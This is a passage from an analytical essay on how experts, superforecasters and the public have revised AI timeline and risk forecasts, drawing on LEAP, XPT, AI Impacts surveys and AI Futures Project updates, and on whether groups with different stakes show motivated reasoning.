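The advisers' weight of roughly a quarter is a poor guide to what such an experiment would find. An adviser can reject a base rate just by saying that her case is different, but to reject an expert's figure for current software she has to say what the expert got wrong about tasks she knows well. Researchers would therefore also have to ask her which past cases she considered comparable, preferably before she saw how they had turned out.

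*Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026), a randomised trial by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Harvard Business School and Northwestern, may add evidence on how beliefs about AI respond to information. The researchers registered it in February 2026 as a study of beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, and they plan to end it on 30 September 2026. The registration contains no results, and the researchers have kept the design confidential so that participants don't find out about it. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether the trial includes base rates.

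## Have forecasters revised their AI timelines as results came in, and who was closer?

Most groups of forecasters have moved their AI timelines earlier since 2022, and most still underestimated progress. In the XPT, domain experts' AI forecasts were closer to the actual results than superforecasters' were, although superforecasters revised further in a later panel. These forecasters were responding to years of real news, unlike participants in the experiments in which people read a single message. But many of the best-known surveys have different respondents each time, so the average answer can change even if nobody changes their mind.

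### The same people, nine months apart

LEAP largely avoids this problem by surveying the same panel repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists how much AI would matter by 2040 in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times.

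The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies by their effect on society, devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Panellists give a probability for each level, and the expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. A panellist who gives levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 7.5. Moving 20 percentage points from level 7 to level 8 raises it to 7.7.

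| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The average expert therefore revised about as much as the woman in the example. The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. That group could include people who revised a lot, because one point is the distance from credit cards to electricity. A panellist could revise by four times the experts' average and still be among the 74%. Another 15% moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down by more than a point. Many of these large changes may be noise, since people may not remember what they said nine months earlier, and the changes in the two directions mostly cancelled out.

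Superforecasters ended almost exactly where the experts had started, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely moved from "technology of the decade" in the summer of 2025 to "technology of the century" by the following spring. They may have been responding to the experts' published forecasts or to the same news the experts saw. Nobody can say whether their shift of 0.39 was too small or too large, because that depends on how strong the year's evidence was.

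### Forecasting what the panel will think

LEAP asks its panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which they expect this if it happens. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question can eventually be settled because it asks about the panel's opinion, but panellists must therefore forecast opinion as well as technology.

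The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree this century that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The experts' overall probability for 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so it would be wrong to report that they expect AGI by then. They gave a 75% chance by 2065 if the panel agrees this century, which means their overall probability reaches 50% around 2057.

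An earlier LEAP question shows how easy this format is to misread. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. A forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose it should answer 23%, but so should one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the first is certain that most panellists won't choose it. The institute first reported the figure as an ordinary probability. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion below the forum post *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

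### When different people answer

The longest series of surveys on AI timelines comes from the research group AI Impacts, which asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest, which they answered in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

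The surveys used different samples of researchers, and AI Impacts changed its recruitment just when the answers changed most. In 2022 it had 738 respondents from two conferences. In 2023 it had 2,778, according to Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and recruited from six venues. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so many researchers probably changed their minds, but the totals don't show how much of the 12-year shift came from new respondents. The later shift of five years is smaller but easier to interpret, because AI Impacts recruited from six venues both times.

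For its latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received replies from only about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts recruits.

Question wording changes the forecasts more than any of these revisions did. In the same survey, the forecast date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. XPT participants were inconsistent too. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by 2072), a difference that the two extra years can hardly explain.

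The headline years also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If someone gives a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 35% within fifty, her 50% date falls after the last year she gave, so the analyst's choice of curve determines it.

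Researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The shift in opinion was smaller than this suggests, because researchers tend to choose round numbers. Across all versions of the question, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more. If 2% of researchers had chosen 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

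Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has the same problem of changing participants. In October 2022 its forecasters expected a weak form of AGI in 2028 and a stronger form in 2040. In July 2026 its question list showed August 2028 for the weak form and October 2032 for the stronger one. Between those dates, the forecasts moved both earlier and later.

The forecast date for weak AGI stayed at 2028 for almost four years, but an unchanged date can hide a large update. In Davidson's formula for someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived, the chance of success within *n* years reaches 50% when *n* equals the virtual failures plus the real ones. Each further year of failure therefore adds a year to the expected wait, and since a year has also passed, the date moves two years later. By this formula, the date should have slipped by more than seven years.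 That it didn't suggests that encouraging news roughly offset the passing time.

### One team's revisions and reasons

Surveys seldom show why forecasters revised their timelines, but the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes its reasons. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and then speeds up its own development. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was later, as usually happens when a forecast spreads some of the probability over distant years.

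The group first revised its timelines towards later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that it did so at the end of December 2025. Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his forecast was now around 2030.

The later updates are easier to compare because all the forecasts in the table are for the same milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

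| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four main reasons for the April revision. Most concern the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks it completes with a stated success rate, measured in hours of a human expert's time.

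1. METR had published a new version of the measure, which showed faster growth.
2. Results had come in for three new AI models.
3. Kokotajlo now thought that the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months, instead of every 5.5.
4. Kokotajlo had been so impressed by one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

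Unlike the others, the last reason changes the target instead of the measured trend. Dividing the target by three removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about six months, roughly a third of Kokotajlo's whole revision. He may well have been right, but outsiders can't check how impressed he should have been the way they can check a doubling time against METR's data.

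In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier and added two new methods. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months:

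$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That gives May 2028, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. With a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would have brought the date forward to November 2027. He used 5 months partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who believed growth was slower. This is a rare documented case of an AI forecaster giving weight to advice, and it moved the date in this calculation about six months later.

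The largest revision came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

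All of the team's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is a different milestone from the Automated Coder, so the November date doesn't belong in the table. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder at the time was January 2030, so he probably revised his forecast more.

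The team used several methods, including simple extrapolations that gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also ran the existing model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for the milestone was February 2027. Discarding the other simulations is a way of applying Bayes' rule, and it works well if the model is sound. But the model gave so little probability to what happened that it may be wrong, and the remaining simulations would have the same faults. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

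METR was also uncertain about its estimate, and wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. At the low end, AI would have contributed a factor of only about 1.2, if it again accounted for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale.

Other people also revised their timelines in response to the report. An error in METR's estimate would affect all their new forecasts, so these forecasts don't independently confirm one another.

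### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 of the 172 XPT questions that have known answers. Four of the 38 were about the performance of AI systems: their scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY), and gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

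| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every question, but they were wrong too. They expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems did it less than three years after the forecasting tournament ended in October 2022. Counting from that date, the experts' expected wait was nearly three times as long as the actual one, and the superforecasters' was more than four times as long.

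How strongly do these results favour the experts? Dividing their probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each outcome, and if the four were independent, the ratios would multiply:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3} \times \frac{25}{7.2} \times \frac{43.5}{20.1} \times \frac{8.6}{2.3} \approx 65$$

The four surprises are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced them all. If they count as one, the ratio is between 2 and 4, which is respectable evidence but wouldn't persuade anyone who had good reasons to trust superforecasters more.

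Superforecasters were closer than experts on climate technology, unlike on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology, where progress stalled, but less accurate on AI, where it accelerated. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

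Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

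### Who was closer after 2025?

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress as well. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel to predict the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The best result at that point was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

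Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. In April the AI Futures team had estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months. If the doubling time were four months, the figure would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The panel expected growth to slow further after 2026. Its median expert gave 2030 as the year by which an AI system would have an even chance of managing eight-hour tasks at the same success rate, which implies that the next doubling would take more than two years. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

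In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. He includes himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

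AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. LEAP's experts expected faster progress. Their median probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 was 60%, although Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them gave only 30%. In September 2026 AI appeared to solve one, but mathematicians may need years to confirm the result. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

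AI company leaders come out well in his comparison, despite their incentive to be optimistic. He writes that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who assumed that what they predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months would have done well. That can still mean taking up to three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, something a leader predicted in two years would take two to six years. Leaders also tend to make predictions in interviews and essays, so someone has to decide afterwards which remarks count as forecasts.

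Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and that his own prediction for AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises the combined forecast as about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

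When progress is fast, everyone who predicted fast progress looks accurate, whatever their reasons. An executive who always says "next year" will be the closest forecaster in such a period, but the furthest off if progress slows. Most of these forecasts cover the same few years of the same technology, so they are weak evidence about who will be closer if conditions change.

### From test scores to the end of the century

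The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the institute could have missed a weak link. But there is also good reason to expect little connection. To revise her estimate of extinction risk, a forecaster needs evidence that is more likely if AI will kill everyone than if it won't. An Olympiad gold medal mainly shows that AI is improving quickly, and in the 2023 project both the sceptics and the concerned group already thought powerful AI was likely this century. They disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards, and mathematics tests don't measure that.

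Fast progress still matters because it leaves more of the century in which advanced AI could do harm. Suppose the median superforecaster, who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38%, decides that progress this fast is twice as likely in a world that ends in extinction as in one that doesn't. Her estimate should rise to about 0.76%. To reach the AI experts' 3%, she would have to think it about eight times as likely.

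Some XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will be more informative, but mostly if something surprising happens. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is 9. If he doesn't, the ratio in the superforecasters' favour is 0.99/0.91, or less than 1.1, so that outcome would hardly count against the experts. Only five domain experts answered the question, so even a surprise would be weak evidence about experts in general.

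### When a late revision is reasonable

A forecaster who revised late may have ignored the evidence, or may not have had enough of it earlier. Todd gives two reasons for his own slowness, and they differ in this respect. One was a mistake. He hadn't appreciated that a test score rising from 2% to 4% has improved about as much as one rising from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, both are gains of a little over one bit, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.3 bits.

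His other reason is easier to defend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the two. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to a horizon that doubles every seven months and one that doubles every four. After six months the fast trend is ahead by a factor of about 1.56. If measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.5, in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a result exactly on the fast trend has a likelihood ratio of:

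$$\exp\left(\frac{(\ln 1.56)^2}{2(\ln 1.5)^2}\right) \approx 1.8$$

She should move from 50% to about 65%. If she instead sees her first result after a year, the trends differ by a factor of 2.4, the likelihood ratio is about 11, and she should move to 92%. The answer wasn't obvious at six months, though someone looking back from the end of the year will think it was.

The blogger thezvi makes the opposite complaint about November 2026 in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He agrees that timelines should have shortened, though he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he thinks many people were only making a revision they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own rapid progress for months.

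Whether he is right depends partly on how strong those statements were as evidence. Suppose a forecaster thought a company would announce rapid internal progress 90% of the time if it was real and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should move her from 20% to 27%. If she thought METR would report such progress 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't, its report would have a ratio of 8 and should move her from 27% to 75%. She would be following Bayes' rule if she barely reacted to the company in the summer and revised sharply in November. This doesn't excuse people who also ignored the rising benchmark scores, which they could have looked up themselves.

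## Does motivated reasoning differ between groups with different stakes in AI?

Nobody has shown that motivated reasoning differs between these groups. People in different jobs sometimes give very different forecasts about AI, and each group has reasons to prefer certain answers. But people choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe, and they learn different things once they start work, and no study has separated these effects from motive. The most direct evidence comes from the XPT and concerns people who strongly believe that AI is a grave risk.

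### What each group might want to believe

The table lists a belief that would suit each group and a reason for its members to resist that belief. Both are inferences from people's circumstances, and nobody has measured how much each group wants its belief to be true.

| Group | A belief that would suit them | A reason to resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Powerful AI is close, and their company can control it | They could ruin the company by building for demand that never comes |
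| Company staff | Their shares will rise and their work does good | They and their families would suffer too if the work proved dangerous |
| AI safety researchers | The danger is real, so their work matters | They would rather be safe |
| Academic critics | Current methods will disappoint, as they have said in print | Grants and students go to fields that look important |
| Superforecasters | The caution that made their reputation also works for AI | They would lose that reputation by missing a historic change |
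| Investors in AI | Demand for AI will keep growing | They lose their own money if they are wrong |
| Exposed workers | Machines can't do their job | An early warning would give them time to retrain |

A company that predicts powerful AI may attract investors and talented staff, but predicting dangerous AI may attract regulators and lawsuits. The two predictions overlap, because a technology that could put millions out of work must also be very capable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites two warnings of job losses. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. These warnings could be advertising or honest admissions that do the companies no good, and we can't tell which from the statements alone.

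Leaders may also say things they don't believe, as Flyvbjerg argued transport promoters do. An executive who exaggerates to raise money is misleading her investors, but her exaggeration is motivated reasoning only if she has also convinced herself.

### The strongest believers in AI risk

The XPT's strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts only for the long run. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues see both findings as consistent with their suggestion that people look for confirming evidence more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

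This explanation is plausible, but it isn't mainly about stakes. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher who previously studied cognitive bias, lists four main sources of confirmation bias: motivated reasoning, different prior beliefs, discounting of evidence, and a tendency to make one's beliefs fit together. A forecaster could therefore look mainly for confirming evidence even without wanting a particular answer to be true.

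If the lack of feedback encourages extreme forecasts, it should encourage very low ones as well as very high ones. A sceptic who gives extinction by 2100 a one-in-a-million chance is as safe from embarrassment as a forecaster who gives it 50%.

A difference in causal models could produce the same pattern of forecasts. Suppose two people agree that AI can't threaten humanity's survival before 2045. One thinks the chance of extinction in each later year is 0.5%, and the other thinks it is 0.01%. For 2030 they both say zero. For the end of 2099, after 55 years of risk, they say:

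$$1 - 0.995^{55} \approx 24\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.9999^{55} \approx 0.5\%$$

The first person's forecasts look extreme for the distant future and ordinary for the near future, although neither person has looked for evidence to confirm their view. The 2023 adversarial collaboration partly supports this explanation, because both sides expected powerful AI this century and disagreed mostly about what would follow. Strong proponents also don't seem to be poor forecasters in general, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between XPT participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

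People may also have entered the field because they were already worried. According to the tournament's organisers, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. These figures cover experts on all the tournament's subjects, so the shares among strong AI-risk proponents could differ.

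People in such a network can also learn from one another. Deferring to colleagues who have studied a question for years can be reasonable, even if it makes a group's opinions more alike than its evidence justifies. The network would also distort people's idea of what outsiders think. A researcher whose colleagues all put the risk near 20% will probably guess too high when she predicts the median of a mixed group.

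### Misjudging what others think

The ordinary habit of assuming that others think as we do could explain why some people overestimate others' concern, even though the error can look like a sign of bias. Suppose a group's median forecast is 1%, and each member's guess at that median falls halfway, in log-odds, between the true median and her own forecast. Someone whose own forecast is 0.5% will guess about 0.7%, which is nearly right, while someone at 30% will guess about 6%. Both assume to the same degree that others think as they do, but the second person makes a much bigger mistake because her own forecast is further from the median.

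The same habit could explain another result from the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of risk. They may have understood the debate better, but most participants gave low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate who assumed that others agreed would also have scored well.

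People misjudge what others forecast about AI even when researchers haven't selected them for their strong views. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, the ability to perceive or feel things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Participants also guessed what the two groups would say. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the true medians, although in one version of the question they judged their own group accurately. If people know their own group's views better than those of other groups, people who are strongly concerned about AI risk could misjudge the XPT's participants for the same reason. The comparison is loose because forecasting whether AI systems will have feelings differs from forecasting whether they will kill anyone.

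### Similar forecasts from different groups

If stakes strongly influenced people's beliefs about AI progress, groups with different stakes should give different answers to the same questions. A 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues is a rough test of this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

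The groups' average forecasts were close. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the average probability of moderate or rapid progress as 62% among AI experts (the industry and policy groups combined), 61% among economists, 59% among the public and 55% among superforecasters. Forecasts differed far more within groups. For example, the middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%.

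Groups differed more about what rapid progress would do to the US economy. The table shows their median forecasts for around 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Annual growth, expected | Annual growth, if AI progress is rapid | Participation, expected | Participation, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
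| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

AI experts expected the most growth. In the investment newsletter article *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement attributes this partly to "talking your own book", or promoting something you have money in. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the experts' other forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, they expected the largest fall in labor force participation and 8% unemployment in 2050, while economists expected 6%. They also expected a typical household to earn $95,000 a year, while economists expected $100,000. People promoting AI would have little reason to predict higher unemployment and lower household income than economists did.

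Two other details weaken Klement's explanation. The public also forecast faster growth than economists did, and most of the public has no AI business to promote. Nearly half of the AI experts were policy specialists, who may have made either the high growth forecasts or the gloomy ones. The paper mostly combines their answers with those of industry staff, so readers can't tell how the people with the clearest financial stake answered.

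Economists have broadly similar professional interests, so Karger and colleagues' breakdown of the variation in their forecasts of growth in 2030 is useful here. Most of the variation was each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16.1%, and disagreement about the likelihood of the scenarios made up only 0.3%. About 98% of the disagreement between economists was therefore about what AI would do to the economy rather than how fast AI would improve. Some of that disagreement may reflect different ideas of what "rapid" progress means. But the result suggests that people with similar stakes can still disagree a great deal because they have different models of how an economy absorbs new technology. Motive could influence the choice of model, since Kunda's motivated reasoners also have respectable justifications for their conclusions.

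The survey can't rule out motivated reasoning either. Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed it, and it took participants eight hours on average. People willing to spend that long may be unusually careful or unusually interested in AI. Opposing wishes could also cancel out within a group if some AI staff hope for rapid progress and others fear it.

Groups differed far more in their policy preferences than in their predictions. In the same survey, 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Dreksler and her colleagues found that AI researchers and the public both gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, but 66% of the public wanted governments to start regulating such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers, whose field the rules would affect. Self-interest may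 explain these differences, but economists may also know more about the costs of a job guarantee, and researchers may have a clearer idea of what regulation would involve.

### Safety researchers, academics and industry

The gaps are wider in Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which groups AI specialists by workplace. The table shows average agreement before the reading, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

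| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff were the most likely to call the risks overstated, as you would expect if they had a financial motive. But they were also the least likely to think existing methods can produce AGI, which you would not expect from people who benefit from hype. They also objected to safety work even less than safety researchers did.

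The groups are too small to support much of a conclusion. The safety researchers' averages for Field's nine statements are all multiples of 1/7, and the industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, so there were probably 7 safety researchers and 14 people from industry. The difference of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be chance, but the gap of 1.7 between safety researchers and academics on overstated risks is too large to dismiss as chance.

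Selection could explain much of that larger gap. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field himself was based, and people who think the risks are overstated have little reason to apply. The two groups also differed in knowledge. Among the academics, 70% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek the same means, or knew only its name.

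Field also found that people who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly (an average of 3.4), while those who said nobody should ever build AGI averaged 1.8. This could be wishful thinking, but the belief could equally come first, since someone who is sure the off switch will work has a good reason to want AGI sooner.

### Why a gap between groups doesn't reveal a motive

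Selection can create a large gap between groups without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 100 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% and 900 put it at 1%. Half of the worried students go into AI safety, and so do 1% of the others. The new safety researchers are 50 worried people and nine unworried ones, with an average estimate of about 26%. The average among everyone else is about 2.5%. This tenfold difference arises without any learning, deference to colleagues or motivated reasoning.

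These averages also don't measure how either group would respond to news. Suppose new evidence is twice as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 26% should move to 41%, and an outsider at 2.5% should move to 4.9%. If both do, neither is biased in how they respond, even though their forecasts remain far apart. Two groups with the same average could also differ in bias if one accepts bad news readily and the other explains it away.

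People who accuse forecasters of motivated reasoning usually don't check whether the same accusation applies to the other side. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay that argues for dismissing low-confidence forecasts about the distant future, objects that experts are "all subject to the same inherent cognitive biases we all suffer". If everyone has these biases, they are just as good a reason to distrust people who dismiss the risk. Similarly, an executive who warns about AI might be advertising its power, and one who calls it safe might be protecting her profits. If a critic could find a motive for either statement, finding one is not evidence of bias, because the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1.

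An accusation of motivated reasoning is useful when it implies a prediction that could be wrong. For example, if financial interest biases AI company staff, they should respond normally to evidence that AI is powerful but too weakly to equally strong evidence that it is dangerous. If safety researchers are motivated to defend their life's work, they should accept alarming results about AI's dangers more readily than reassuring ones.

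### Separating motive from selection and knowledge

Researchers could test these predictions by following people who apply for jobs at an AI company or for places on a safety fellowship. They would compare applicants who narrowly succeeded with applicants who narrowly failed, since both groups wanted the job and probably started with similar beliefs. A lottery among qualified applicants would be better still. The test would have these steps:

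1. Before the decision, applicants estimate the answers to questions about AI's abilities and dangers that the researchers can already check, such as how often a particular system failed a safety test.
2. They receive messages, some welcome and some unwelcome, each with a stated chance of being true, and revise their estimates. They do the same for a neutral subject.
3. After the decision, but before the successful applicants start work, everyone repeats the exercise with new questions.

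A successful applicant has a stake as soon as she accepts the offer, but she hasn't yet met her colleagues or seen internal results. If her responses change in the few weeks before she starts, inside knowledge and social learning are unlikely to be the cause. The design includes a neutral topic because Coutts found asymmetric updating even on questions people had no reason to care about.

To score the results, researchers would calculate what share of the correct change in log-odds each person made. Suppose that after the decision, successful applicants make 80% of the correct change on welcome news about AI and 50% on unwelcome news, compared with 70% and 60% on the neutral subject. Their asymmetry specific to AI is:

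$$(0.80 - 0.50) - (0.70 - 0.60) = 0.20$$

If applicants to an AI company showed no bias in revising their forecasts before the company's decision, and the unsuccessful ones still showed none afterwards, the successful applicants' new stake is the best explanation for any change in their bias. Researchers would still need to check whether rejection had created a different motive, because a disappointed applicant may enjoy hearing that the company's technology doesn't work.

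Nobody appears to have run such a test. The XPT and LEAP recorded revisions by people who had chosen their own careers, so their stakes were not randomly assigned. The experiment with German tax advisers randomly assigned information but not stakes. Experiments with mock litigants did randomly assign stakes, but they were not about AI. Field's survey included far too few safety researchers to show whether they responded differently from everyone else.

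## What helps people revise more accurately?

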